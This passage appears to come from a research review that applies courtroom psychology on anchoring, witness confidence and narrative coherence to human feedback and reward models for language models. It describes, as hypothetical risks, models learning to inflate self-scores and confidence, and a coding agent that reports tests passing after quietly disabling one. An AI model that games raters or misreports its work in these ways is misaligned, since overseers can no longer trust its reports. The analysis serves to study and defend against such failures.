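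Reyna, Hans and colleagues (2015) tested the idea with a road accident case. *From Meaning to Money* (Hans, Helm and Reyna, 2018) summarises the experiment. The jury's foreman opened the discussion by mentioning a sum, which was the national median income for some participants and the cost of renovating the courtroom for others. The foreman also described the sum as relatively large or small, for example as "way above" the median income.

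Large and small income figures produced different awards regardless of how the foreman described them. With the renovation figures, the award depended on the foreman's description. Awards also varied less after an income figure than after a renovation figure or no figure. Bystranowski and colleagues estimated the difference between high and low anchors at d = 0.93 for income and 0.54 for renovations, but each estimate is based on only 44 people.

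Hans and colleagues then ran a cleaner version with 154 people, leaving out remarks about whether the sum was large. A large income figure raised awards and a small one lowered them. Large and small renovation figures made no significant difference.

The form of the number also matters. McAuliff and Bornstein (2010), whose experiment is in the legal meta-analysis, gave 180 people a request for pain and suffering expressed as $175,000, $7,300 a month, $240 a day or $10 an hour, which all come to about the same total over the two years in question. The hourly rate and the lump sum raised awards above those of people who heard no request, while the monthly rate did not. People must have interpreted the figure rather than simply drifting towards its digits, because "10" raised awards as "175,000" did. They can't have interpreted it by working out the total, which was about the same in every version.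 A model's claim to be "90% sure" might likewise affect raters differently from a claim to be wrong one time in ten.

### What an anchor changes

Suppose a rater would normally give an answer 60 out of 100, sees that the model gave it 90, and awards it 70. Psychologists explain such shifts in several ways, and the explanations lead to different predictions about which feedback formats are safe.

The oldest explanation for anchoring is insufficient adjustment. The rater starts at 90, recognises that it is too high, and works downwards, but stops too soon, at the first score that seems acceptable.

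Another explanation for anchoring is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. The rater first considers whether the answer could deserve 90 and looks for reasons that it might, such as a clear structure or a correct first step. She rejects 90, but she still has those reasons in mind when she picks her own score, so she thinks better of the answer than she would have without the anchor.

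Under scale distortion, her opinion of the answer stays the same, but the numbers look different to her. Next to 90, a score of 60 seems lower than it did before, so she needs a higher number to express the same opinion.

Bystranowski and colleagues tested two predictions. If selective recall causes anchoring, the effect should be stronger when people first have to say whether the right figure is above or below the anchor. It was somewhat, but not significantly, stronger in experiments that compared high and low anchors, and no stronger in those that compared an anchor with no anchor. If scale distortion causes anchoring, the effect should be weaker on a scale with fixed limits, which leaves less room for distortion. It was weaker in one kind of experiment and stronger in the other. These results don't support either theory well, but none of the legal studies was designed to test scale distortion.

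Raters usually work with fixed-limit scales, and anchoring remained substantial on them, at 0.79 for an anchor compared with no anchor and 0.75 for a high anchor compared with a low one. A ten-point scale therefore does not prevent anchoring by itself.

Judgements other than the number separate the theories better. In Chapman and Bornstein's experiment, larger demands increased awards without changing how badly hurt jurors thought the plaintiff was, which suggests that only their use of the dollar scale changed. But a sample of 56 could easily miss a modest change in opinion. And according to The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*, jurors who heard larger demands were also more inclined to think the defendant liable, which distortion of a dollar scale can't explain. Campbell, Chao and colleagues (2016) found a small effect in the other direction: a very large demand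 made jurors less willing to find the defendant liable. So a stated number can change what people believe about the case, either because they treat it as evidence or because it damages the credibility of the side that named it.

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) explain why the number is the weakest part of the judgement. In their model of punitive damages, jurors feel outrage at what the defendant did, turn it into an intention to punish, and then convert that intention into dollars. People agree fairly well about the outrage and the punishment but disagree widely about the dollars, because they have no standard for how many dollars a given amount of outrage is worth and rely on an anchor instead. Hans and colleagues cite later studies in which people likewise agreed more about how severe an injury was than about what to award for it.

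This is a good argument for asking people questions they can answer consistently. It is weaker evidence about anchors, because people could agree about outrage without an anchor and still be swayed by one.

### Ratings and comparisons

Whether pairwise comparison protects raters from anchoring depends on which of these theories is right. A rater who only has to say which answer is better doesn't convert her opinion into a number, so a distorted number scale can't affect her choice. Insufficient adjustment shouldn't affect it either, since she has no score to adjust. But if the anchor has changed her opinion of an answer, she will compare the answers with that changed opinion.

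An invented example shows how much is at stake. Without anchors, a rater would give answer A 60 points and answer B 70. The model claims a score of 90 for A and 50 for B. Suppose each claim pulls the rating a quarter of the way towards itself:

rating = 0.75 × unanchored score + 0.25 × claimed score

A now gets 67.5 and B gets 65, so the worse answer wins. With this formula, a misleading pair of claims reverses the order whenever the gap between the claims is more than three times the gap in quality. Here the claims differ by 40 and the quality differs by 10.

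In a direct comparison, the same rater would still choose B if only her use of the scale has changed, but she would choose A if her opinions have shifted as much as her ratings.

Developers don't get this protection if they collect a separate rating for each answer and derive preferences from the ratings. A's 67.5 ranks above B's 65 in the dataset whichever theory is right. A graded comparison is only partly protected, because "much better" and "slightly better" are also points on a scale, and an anchor could change how strongly a rater prefers an answer without changing which answer they prefer.

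If both answers carry the same anchor, the problem mostly disappears. With a claimed score of 90 for each, A gets 67.5 and B gets 75. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, but B, the better answer, still scores higher.

The jury evidence is mixed, so pairwise comparison should probably reduce anchoring without eliminating it. It could also increase deference to the model. When two answers appear side by side with the claims "90" and "50", a hurried rater can simply rank them by those numbers. This would not be anchoring in the strict sense, but the label would be just as wrong.

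Researchers could settle this for raters by attaching random self-scores to answers of known quality. One group would rate the answers separately and another would compare them in pairs. If the self-scores changed the ratings but not the choices, the distortion would lie in the scale, and developers could rely on comparisons. If they changed both by a similar amount, switching to comparisons would help little.

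### Anchors in feedback collection

Several numbers in a rating task resemble anchors that researchers have tested on jurors. The effects below compare each courtroom anchor with no anchor, and are Bystranowski and colleagues' estimates before correcting for publication bias. Pairing these anchors with numbers in rating tasks is a judgement based on resemblance, and none of the effects was measured on raters.

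| Number in a rating task | Closest courtroom anchor | Effect on jurors or judges (d) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's score or stated probability for its own answer | The plaintiff's demand | 0.82 |
| A maximum in the guidelines, such as "at most 6 if a source is missing" | A legal cap on damages | 0.99 |
| A pre-filled label that the rater can change | The foreman's opening suggestion | 0.12 to 0.83 |
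| The score the rater gave the previous item | A number unrelated to the case | 0.52 |

The figure for caps comes from only five effects and could be far from the true value. The range for the foreman's suggestion covers the four versions in the experiment by Reyna and colleagues.

Like other errors, anchoring harms a reward model most when the anchor correlates with particular kinds of answer. A slider that starts at 50 pulls every rating towards 50, which narrows the gaps between answers but doesn't change their order. A rater's previous score can also act as an anchor, but it varies from item to item, so it mostly adds random error if the items come in random order.

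The model's own score is different because the model produces it. If raters give higher ratings to answers that claim a score of 95 than to equally good answers that claim 70, training can teach the model to claim higher scores, just as it can teach the model to sound confident.

Stated probabilities can still be useful when they track accuracy, so an experiment with random claims would show how much raters change their judgements, but not how much they should change them.

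Pre-filled labels can also produce misleading agreement, because every rater sees the same suggestion, right or wrong.

Hans, Reed and colleagues found in *Guiding Jurors' Damage Award Decisions* that numbers can increase agreement among mock jurors without improving their judgement. In three experiments with a combined 1,064 people, participants decided what to award for a mild or a severe concussion. Some heard the plaintiff's lawyer explain, in words, dollar figures or both, how to place the injury on a scale. The dollar figures reduced the spread of awards for severe injuries in all three experiments. They did not help participants distinguish severe injuries from mild ones in their awards, which participants did well without help. Participants found the guidance useful, especially when it combined words and figures.

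Guidelines for raters often define the points of a scale in a similar way. If raters agreed more when using such guidelines, that alone would not show that the guidelines had increased their sensitivity.

### Counter-anchors

The obvious way for defence lawyers to counter a plaintiff's high number is to propose a low one, but they have often hesitated to do so for fear that a jury will take any figure from them as an admission that the defendant owes something.

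Campbell, Chao and colleagues tested this with a shortened medical malpractice trial. The plaintiff demanded either $250,000 or $5 million for harm such as pain and suffering. The defence either replied that any award should be no more than $50,000, ignored the demand, or attacked it as outrageous. Each participant decided alone on liability and damages, and the researchers then combined these decisions at random into simulated juries of twelve.

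The $5 million demand led to much larger awards than the $250,000 demand, and the slight loss on liability did not cancel the gain. The meta-analysis includes two comparisons of high and low demands from this study, with effects of 1.71 and 1.19. The defence's choice of reply made some difference against the $250,000 demand, but no reply worked well against the $5 million demand. Offering $50,000 did not make jurors more likely to find the defendant liable, so the lawyers' fear that it would seems misplaced, but the benefit was also small.

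The wider evidence on counter-anchors is inconsistent. In experiments that compared an anchor with no anchor, the average effect was 0.40 with a second number and 0.63 without one. In experiments that compared high and low anchors, the average effect was larger with a second number (1.18) than without one (0.84), though this difference could easily be chance. Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that counter-anchors help somewhat but can't remove most of the first number's influence.

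Telling people to disregard a stated number may not work. The Law Project describes an experiment in which judges learned of a figure from settlement talks and were reminded that the law required them to ignore it. Their awards still rose by 172%.

Stein and Drouin (2018) tried to reduce anchoring in three conditions, which Bystranowski and colleagues label "ignore", "identify" and "counter" in their meta-analysis. The remaining differences between high and low anchors were 0.25, 0.21 and 0.76 respectively. Bystranowski and colleagues cite the study as support for making people aware of anchoring, but they don't describe what participants had to do in each condition, so the labels are a poor basis for ranking the methods. They also left debiasing out of their main analysis because too few studies had tested it. Prompting people to consider the opposite conclusion might also reduce anchoring.

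For raters, a counter-anchor might be a second system's lower score shown beside the model's own. The malpractice experiment gives little reason to expect this to help much, and the second score would add its own errors to the labels. A defence lawyer usually can't keep the plaintiff's number from the jury, because most American courts let the plaintiff's lawyer name a sum. A developer, however, can remove a self-score before the rater sees the answer, or have raters commit to their own answer before they see the model's. A probability in the model's reasoning is harder to remove, because taking it out may change what the answer claims.

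## Confidence as a sign of accuracy

Sources can express confidence in words as well as in probabilities. Witnesses say "I'm positive" or "I think that's him", and chatbots use similar phrases. Psychologists have studied their effect mainly in eyewitness cases, where a confident mistake can send an innocent person to prison. In May 2025 the US National Registry of Exonerations listed 3,676 exonerations since 1989, 995 of them involving a mistaken identification, according to *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*.

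### How much weight jurors give it

*Eyewitness confidence and mock juror decisions of guilt* (Slane and Dodson, 2022) combined 35 studies of how a witness's confidence affects mock jurors' judgements of guilt and of the identification's accuracy. The average effects ranged from 0.21 to 0.36.

Averages like these don't show whether confidence leads jurors to neglect better evidence. An experiment by Cutler, Penrod and Dexter, described in Penrod and Cutler (1989), *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking*, is more informative because it varied ten features of eyewitness evidence. The mock jurors, 321 students and 129 experienced jurors, watched a 45-minute video of a trial for robbing a liquor store. The clerk had picked the defendant out of a police line-up. Versions of the trial differed in whether the robber had covered his hair, whether the clerk had seen the line-up after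 two days or two weeks, and whether the other people in it resembled the robber, among other things. The clerk said she was either 80% or 100% confident.

When the eyewitness was 100% confident, 51% of the jurors convicted, compared with 37% when she was 80% confident. Across the whole sample, none of the other nine features made a substantial difference. The experienced jurors, however, convicted more often when the robber had pointed his gun at the clerk (46%) than when he had kept it hidden (30%), although a visible weapon tends to make identifications less accurate.

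The jurors recalled the circumstances with over 90% accuracy, and the lawyers had stressed them in their closing speeches. The jurors also didn't seem to assume that the clerk had already allowed for the circumstances when she said how confident she was. When the researchers asked them how likely an average person would be to make a correct identification in the same situation, their answers didn't depend on the situation either.

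Penrod and Cutler conclude that jurors give confidence disproportionate weight. Jurors clearly do so relative to the other evidence, but it is less clear that confidence moved them too far. They put the chance of a correct identification at 67% when the clerk was fully confident and 60% when the clerk was 80% sure. Penrod and Cutler cite an average correlation of 0.25 between confidence and accuracy across 35 tests. If half of all witnesses are confident and half are right, that correlation means that 62.5% of the confident witnesses are right and 37.5% of the rest, a gap of 25 points. The comparison is loose, since a witness who is 80% sure is hardly unconfident, but the jurors' difference of 7 points isn't obviously excessive.

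As in the earlier worked example, the evidence that people neglect matters more for a reward model than the size of the confidence effect.

Raters may do better than these jurors because raters read, whereas the jurors watched a video. Hicks (2017), in *Stimulus Material Format Effects on Juror Sensitivity to Eyewitness Accuracy Factors*, pooled earlier studies and found that jurors who read testimony were more sensitive to witnessing conditions than jurors who saw it on video. In a follow-up experiment, people noticed and remembered the conditions in every format, but the format affected how much they used them in reaching their verdicts.

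Confidence also shows in how a witness speaks. In *Speech Style and Impression Formation in a Court Setting* (1978), Erickson and colleagues varied the style of testimony but not its content. People found a witness less credible when the witness often hedged and hesitated. But in *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009), moderately confident expert witnesses were the most credible.

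Whether a witness expresses confidence in words or numbers matters mainly when the witness is less than certain. Dodson and Dobolyi (2017), in *Judging guilt and accuracy*, had 480 people rate a suspect's guilt from 1 to 6 after reading a witness's statement. When the witness was completely certain, ratings were almost the same for words (4.99) as for numbers (5.08). But "80% confident" produced higher ratings (3.96) than phrases such as "fairly confident" (3.49).

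### When confidence is informative

Some American courts now tell jurors to distrust a witness's confidence. Wixted and Wells (2017) argue in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* that a blanket warning leads jurors to disregard good evidence. They reviewed mock-crime experiments and police field studies, and found that highly confident adults were usually right if the line-up was fair. A fair line-up mixes one suspect with several innocent people who look similar. The officer in charge must also not influence the choice, and the witness must state a degree of confidence immediately, the first time anyone tests their memory. Low confidence at that point suggests an error even if the procedure was poor.

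However, high confidence did not predict accuracy in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, which tested children and adults after longer and shorter views. One possible reason is that people fail to allow for a poor view when they judge their own memory.

A witness's confidence at trial may come from something other than memory. Wixted and Wells describe the case of Jennifer Thompson, who confidently told a court in 1985 that Ronald Cotton had raped her. At the original photo line-up, she had hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying "I think this is the guy". The police then confirmed her choice, and she became increasingly sure of it. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

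Wells and Bradfield produced the same change in an experiment, reported in *"Good, You Identified the Suspect"* (1998). They showed people a security video and asked them to pick the gunman from a set of photographs that did not include him, so every choice was wrong. People who were then told that they had identified the suspect remembered being more certain, and having a better view, than people who got no feedback.

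Reward training resembles this feedback in that approval from a rater, like approval from a police officer, can raise expressed confidence without improving accuracy. The analogy is imperfect because the feedback taught Wells and Bradfield's witnesses nothing about the gunman, whereas training on good labels can make a model more accurate as well as more confident. It still gives developers a reason to measure how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy before and after preference training, in case the match gets worse.

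Confidence also predicts which of one person's statements are right better than it predicts which person is right. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite an experiment in which the correlation between confidence and accuracy within each person's answers averaged 0.48. *What People Believe about How Memory Works* explains that the correlation is weaker when comparing different people, partly because some people sound surer than others about everything. Much of the public seems unaware of these limits. In a survey of the US population, 37.1% agreed that the testimony of one confident eyewitness should be enough to convict, while all 16 experts disagreed.

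Raters often compare replies from different models, which makes confidence harder to interpret than when both replies come from the same model. The two replies in a HelpSteer3-Preference item come from different models, so one may sound more confident only because its model sounds more confident about everything.

### When a confident source turns out to be wrong

Confidence can make witnesses less credible when they turn out to be wrong. For *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney and colleagues gave 48 students a transcript of a trial for a campus theft. Jarrett (2007) reports in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* that students normally found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted doubt. The half who read a version in which the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when the thief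 left found the doubtful witness more credible. In another experiment, 103 people heard from two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They favoured the confident one until they learned that both had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about the particular source. In the car accident case, an error unrelated to the accident changed whom people believed. This gives a model in training an incentive to avoid the errors that raters notice, rather than all errors.

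In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when evidence about a source is harder to get. Participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received advice from someone who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could then revise their guesses. The adviser claimed about 95% or about 30% confidence on average, and was either right or wrong about five photographs in a row. The researchers measured influence by dividing the distance a guess moved by the distance between the original guess and the advice, so 0 means the participant ignored the advice and 1 means the participant adopted it.

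In one experiment, 184 people learned the true weight after each of those guesses. They gave the lowest credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong, an average of 2.23 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.84 for advisers who were wrong but unconfident. The accuracy of the advice affected how far people followed it, but the adviser's confidence made no significant difference.

Another experiment varied whether its 377 participants could find out if the adviser had been right. The table shows the average influence of each kind of adviser.

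| Feedback on the adviser | Confident vs unconfident | Accurate vs inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 vs 0.63 (not significant) | 0.82 vs 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 vs 0.60 | 0.77 vs 0.79 (not significant) |
| For sale | 0.77 vs 0.54 | No significant difference |

Feedback cost one lottery ticket per photograph, and a perfect guess earned two. People bought it only 22% of the time. Among those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. People with confident advisers therefore checked the advice less and had fewer chances to discover errors in it. Those who bought feedback were no more influenced by confident advisers than by unconfident ones, but they may already have been more careful people.

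Raters who can search the web are in a similar position to the people who had to pay, because looking up a claim takes time. If they behave the same way, they will check hedged claims more often than unhedged ones. They will then find more of the errors in hedged answers, so those answers will look worse than they are.

Competition between advisers seems to make matters worse. In an earlier version of the weight-guessing task, people could see how confident each of four advisers was before choosing whose advice to buy. *do we prefer confidence or expertise* (2011) reports that, over eight rounds, the confident advisers found more buyers, and advisers responded by giving increasingly precise answers. Buyers did start to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. The escalation disappeared when people could only buy or refuse the advice of a single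 adviser.

Pairwise comparison may protect raters from distorted number scales, as the anchoring research suggests. But it also makes answers compete, which may reward escalating confidence more than separate ratings would. This second effect is inferred from research in which people bought advice about weights. Developers could test for it by collecting both pairwise comparisons and separate ratings of the same answers.

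### Reasons that people can check

A confident witness can also lose credibility by giving a reason. In Dodson and Dobolyi's experiments, participants saw a line-up with the witness's choice marked. Some read only that the witness was certain, while others also read a reason. The reason was either one they could check against the faces ("I remember his nose") or one they could not ("I would never forget him").

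In an experiment with 240 participants, people rated a fully confident witness's accuracy at 87% on average when the witness gave no reason, 86% when the reason couldn't be checked, and 64% when the witness mentioned a visible facial feature. Participants could look at the feature, such as the nose, and see that it was ordinary. In a further experiment with 546 people, mentioning a feature lowered ratings much less when there was no face to look at.

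It isn't clear that this made participants better judges, because the researchers had marked a face at random and there was no right answer to compare the ratings with. Dodson and Dobolyi also cite research in which people recognised faces more accurately when they remembered a specific feature than when a face was merely familiar, so participants may have penalised the more reliable kind of reason.

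Where a witness says "I would never forget him", a chatbot might say "this is well established". If raters mark down specific reasons that look weak but accept vague assurances, training will favour vague assurances. A developer could test whether raters do this by adding each kind of reason to the same right and wrong answers.

### Evidence from raters and reward models

Early studies found signs of a preference for confidence at several stages of RLHF. Crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues missed more errors in assertive answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues found that human judgements in published preference data were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng and colleagues attached confidence scores to answers and found that reward models gave higher rewards to answers with high scores,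 whether or not the answers were good.

Fein and colleagues found the same problem in more recent reward models. Some preference for directness is reasonable, because a direct correct answer is more useful than a hedged correct one. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model that can identify the correct answer should rank a direct correct answer highest, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong answer last. The five models they tested ranked direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones.

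Fein and colleagues largely corrected this bias against hedging without new human judgements. They took pairs of answers that differed only in the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and averaged the differences in the reward model's internal activity. This gave them a direction that corresponded to hedging, and they removed the component along it before the model calculated its score. The corrected models scored direct answers higher on questions where they had ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers higher where they had not. The models therefore seem to have contained some information about their own reliability, which a general penalty for hedging had hidden.

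People can also make good use of hedges that track errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants decided whether to accept an AI partner's contributions. When the researchers added hedges to all the incorrect contributions and none of the correct ones, acceptance of incorrect contributions fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones fell only from 79% to 74%. The gap between the two acceptance rates doubled from 20 to 40 points, which is a gain in sensitivity.

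The researchers could place these hedges perfectly because they knew which contributions were wrong. When the AI system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, only 69% of the hedged contributions were wrong. Acceptance of these wrong contributions fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of the correct ones it had hedged fell from 87% to 49%. The overall differences were not statistically significant, but the pattern looks more like scepticism than sensitivity.

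### Showing raters a track record

If people discount overconfident sources once they know how often those sources are right, developers could grade a sample of the model's answers, group them by stated confidence, and show raters the accuracy for the relevant group beside each new answer. A note might read, "Answers this model gives with 95% confidence are right 65% of the time." The note should appear automatically, since most of Sah's participants would not pay for feedback. Raters may also not form an accurate impression on their own. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators correcting labels suggested by an AI system did not form a strong and lasting impression of its accuracy at the start of the task.

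An invented example shows how a record of past accuracy could help a rater. The rater reads an answer given with 95% confidence and notices an odd step of a kind three times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. Taken at face value, 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that the answer is right. The odd step reduces the odds to about 6 to 1, or 86%, so the rater still accepts the answer. But if the record shows that only 65% of answers given with that confidence were right, the odds start at less than 2 to 1. The same step then lowers the chance that the answer is right to 38%, and the rater rejects an answer they would have accepted without noticing the step.

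A model's record of how often it was right at each confidence level is often less useful to a rater in a pairwise comparison. If one model wrote both answers and gave each 95% confidence, the record shows the same figure for both. If it gave one 95% and the other 60%, and its answers at those levels have been right 65% and 50% of the time, the more confident answer is still more likely to be right, so the record doesn't change the choice. The record is more useful when the answers come from different models. One model's answers might be right 60% of the time when marked 90% confident, while another's are right 75% of the time when marked 70% confident. But then a hurried rater could choose the model with the better record, and the label would no longer reflect the quality of the answers.

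The record also requires ground truth, meaning correct answers from a source other than the raters the record is supposed to help. Developers could use exam questions with answer keys, programs with thorough tests, or a sample of answers that experts have checked. At an accuracy of 65%, 200 graded answers give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Measuring accuracy that precisely at five confidence levels in each of ten subjects would take 10,000 graded answers.

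A developer who has 10,000 graded answers could also train on them directly, so a record of how often the model is right at each level of confidence is most useful if it also applies to questions that nobody has graded. These questions are often harder. A model that is right 65% of the time when it claims 95% confidence on exam questions may be right much less often when it claims the same confidence on open research questions. Experts could check its answers to a small sample of the harder questions to see whether the record still applies.

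The record has to describe the confidence that raters see. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that internally assigns a 70% chance to each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. Its internal probabilities match its accuracy, but if every answer reads "The answer is X", people who trust the wording will be wrong 30% of the time. A record based on the internal probabilities would not show that the wording is overconfident.

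Training can also make the record out of date. Suppose a model expresses certainty in 300 of 1,000 answers and gets 80% of those right and 40% of the rest. If training teaches it to express certainty every time without improving its answers, its accuracy when certain falls to 52%. Raters who still see the old figure of 80% will trust it too much. Developers would have to grade new answers during training to keep the record current. Otherwise, raters would reward unjustified certainty, which the record was meant to discourage.

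Other procedures ask raters to judge how answers express uncertainty. The scoring template in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) gives the lowest score to answers that are confident and entirely wrong, and the highest to answers that are either correct and confident or precise about where they may be mistaken. This is close to the ideal ranking for a reward model, but raters can apply it only if they know which answers are wrong.

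*MetaFaith* (2025) uses a comparison that depends less on ground truth. Raters see three answers to the same question from each of two versions of an assistant, and choose the version that conveys its uncertainty more reliably. If one version gives three different answers and sounds certain each time, raters don't need to know which answer is right to tell that its confidence is unjustified. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), raters also consider whether the wording helps users decide how far to rely on the answer, and the instructions discourage formulaic hedging. But a model that confidently gives the same wrong answer three times would pass this kind of test, and raters have to read six answers to make one judgement.

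## Narrative order and framing

People also judge a claim by whether it fits into a coherent story. According to the story model of the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, jurors reach a verdict by building such a story from the evidence. If raters do something similar, they may favour coherent answers, and language models can write coherent explanations whether or not their answers are correct.

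### The story model

Each witness at a trial describes part of what happened, often out of chronological order, and perhaps nobody saw the crucial moment or knows what the people involved were thinking. A chapter by Pennington and Hastie in *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993) explains how jurors cope with this.

Jurors first arrange the evidence into a story. They expect the story to contain an event that sets things off, a goal, an action and its consequences. If the evidence lacks one of these, they supply it from what they know of similar events. They then learn from the judge which verdicts are possible and what each requires. Finally, they look for the verdict that best matches the story. In a self-defence case, a juror might have to decide whether being "pinned against a wall" counts as being "unable to escape".

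Jurors become confident when their story covers the evidence, has no missing parts, doesn't contradict itself and resembles what they know of the world. They become less confident if a second story does this equally well, or if their own story fits the verdict poorly. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington conclude that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of each source and the strength of each inference.

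*Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1986) found that people from jury pools who chose different verdicts had built different stories, but understood the verdicts in much the same way. An article from the Geophysical Institute at the University of Alaska describes a stabbing case in which jurors drew on their own experience to explain why the defendant had a knife. Upper-middle-class jurors tended to assume that he had gone home to fetch it, which implied a planned attack. Working-class jurors found it easier to believe that he always carried one.

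People also build stories without being asked to. In a memory test after the verdict, mock jurors tended to say they recognised sentences that fitted the story behind their verdict, including some they had never heard.

### The same evidence in story order

People might pick a verdict first and then invent a story to justify it, so these results don't show that stories cause verdicts. To test whether they do, Pennington and Hastie made stories easier or harder to build in an experiment published in 1988. Mock jurors listened to 100 statements from a murder trial, 50 for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence. Each side's statements came either in story order, which followed the events, or in the order witnesses gave them at the original trial. The table shows how many mock jurors convicted.

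| | Defence in witness order | Defence in story order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 78% | 59% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 63% | 31% |

Rearranging the same statements changed the conviction rate by as much as 47 percentage points. Putting the prosecution's evidence in story order raised the conviction rate by 15 points when the defence's evidence was in witness order, and by 28 points when the defence's was in story order. The rate was about the same whether both sides used story order or both used witness order. If this carries over to pairs of AI answers, a good narrative will distort the choice most when only one answer has it.

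The experiment can't show which group judged the case better. Story order may have misled people, or it may have helped them understand evidence that witness order had obscured. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the difference, since people in a later experiment by Pennington and Hastie remembered the evidence equally well whether or not the story was easy to construct.

Pennington and Hastie didn't study extremely violent or emotionally charged cases, so the story model has little support where the evidence is gruesome.

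### Which evidence comes last

Studies conflict on whether the first or last evidence has more influence. In *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts*, Schweitzer and Nuñez (2021) gave people a homicide trial with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence. More people convicted when the last piece was strong. In another experiment, with a different case and six pieces of evidence, they again found an advantage for the last piece and none for the first.

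In *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982), D. C. Pennington, a different researcher from Nancy Pennington, found the opposite. Mock jurors convicted most often when the strongest prosecution witnesses and testimony came first. In *Law and order effects* (2021), 407 law students read a murder case. Later evidence had more influence on their estimates of how likely the suspect was to be guilty, but the order did not affect how many of them convicted.

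Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers ask for judgements. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people four pieces of evidence from each side of a criminal case. Some estimated the probability of guilt after every piece. Their final estimates averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence came last. Others gave an estimate only after each side's complete case, and the order made no significant difference to their estimates.

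The step-by-step estimates also roughly matched what probability theory implied, given each participant's own judgement of how strong each piece of evidence was. This suggests that the order changed how strong the evidence seemed, not how people combined it. If a developer asks raters to score a solution one step at a time, they might pay closer attention to each step, but their scores might also depend too much on the final steps.

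Developers can show two answers in random order, which turns any advantage of coming first or last into random error. They can't do the same for the order of points within an answer, because the model's output determines that order. If raters give extra weight to whatever they read last, training can make the model more likely to end on its strongest point.

### The wording of statistics

The same statistic may have a different effect when it is worded differently. Suppose the DNA in a bloodstain matches a suspect's. An expert could tell the jury that the suspect would have a 0.1% chance of matching if the blood were not his, or that one in every 1,000 people in the city would also match. The second wording draws jurors' attention to other people who could have left the blood, since about 2,000 people would match in a city of two million.

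An AI answer could say that a medicine has a 0.1% risk of a serious side effect or that it harms one patient in 1,000. If raters react differently to the two wordings, a model could learn to use whichever makes its recommendation more attractive. Checking the number would not reveal this, because both versions are correct.

### When coherence is evidence of truth

Coherence is some evidence of truth, because true statements can't contradict each other. How strong that evidence is depends on who chose the facts. If a suspect's story has to fit phone records, a shop receipt and a neighbour's testimony, a false story will probably contradict one of them. If the storyteller also selects the facts, a false story can fit them as well as a true one. A language model usually selects the facts when it reports on its own work.

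A visible contradiction is still a useful warning. In a study by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

People may not notice when a story rests on a guess. In *What's the story* (Hastie, 2008), 20 students thought aloud about lawsuits against large companies. Fifteen relied mainly on a chronological narrative, and they had inferred many of the causal links in their narratives themselves. Those who found a company liable most often explained its conduct by "corporate greed". Only one of the 20 fully considered every legal condition in the judge's instructions.

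Three kinds of AI output carry a similar risk. A mathematical explanation may prove a special case and then state the general result as if it followed. A coding agent may report that it found a bug, fixed it and ran the tests, without mentioning that it disabled a test that kept failing. A model asked why a website slowed down may blame the latest software update because of its timing, although nothing in the logs connects the update to the slowdown.

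An answer can look more reliable if it leaves out its weakest step. In an invented example, an argument needs five independent steps. Four each have a 90% chance of being right and the fifth has a 50% chance, so the whole argument has a 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or 33%, chance of being right. If the answer leaves out the fifth step, a careful rater who considers only the visible steps will put the probability at 66%, twice the correct figure.

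The story model may not describe all rating work. Pennington and Hastie don't expect people to build stories when they make a familiar choice or weigh a few independent facts, so a rater who has already compared many short factual replies may not build one. Rating a long account of an agent's work is more like judging a trial, except that the rater receives a finished story instead of having to build one.

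A poor alternative can also make a story look better. Hastie describes research in which mock jurors convicted more often after hearing a weak defence story than after hearing none. A rater may likewise become too confident in a flawed answer after seeing it beside a worse one.

### Noticing a missing step

*Critical or Compliant* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice errors in AI reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw a picture, a description of a social situation, and an AI model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some read the reasoning intact, while others read a version in which the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants reported whether they saw an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

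| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

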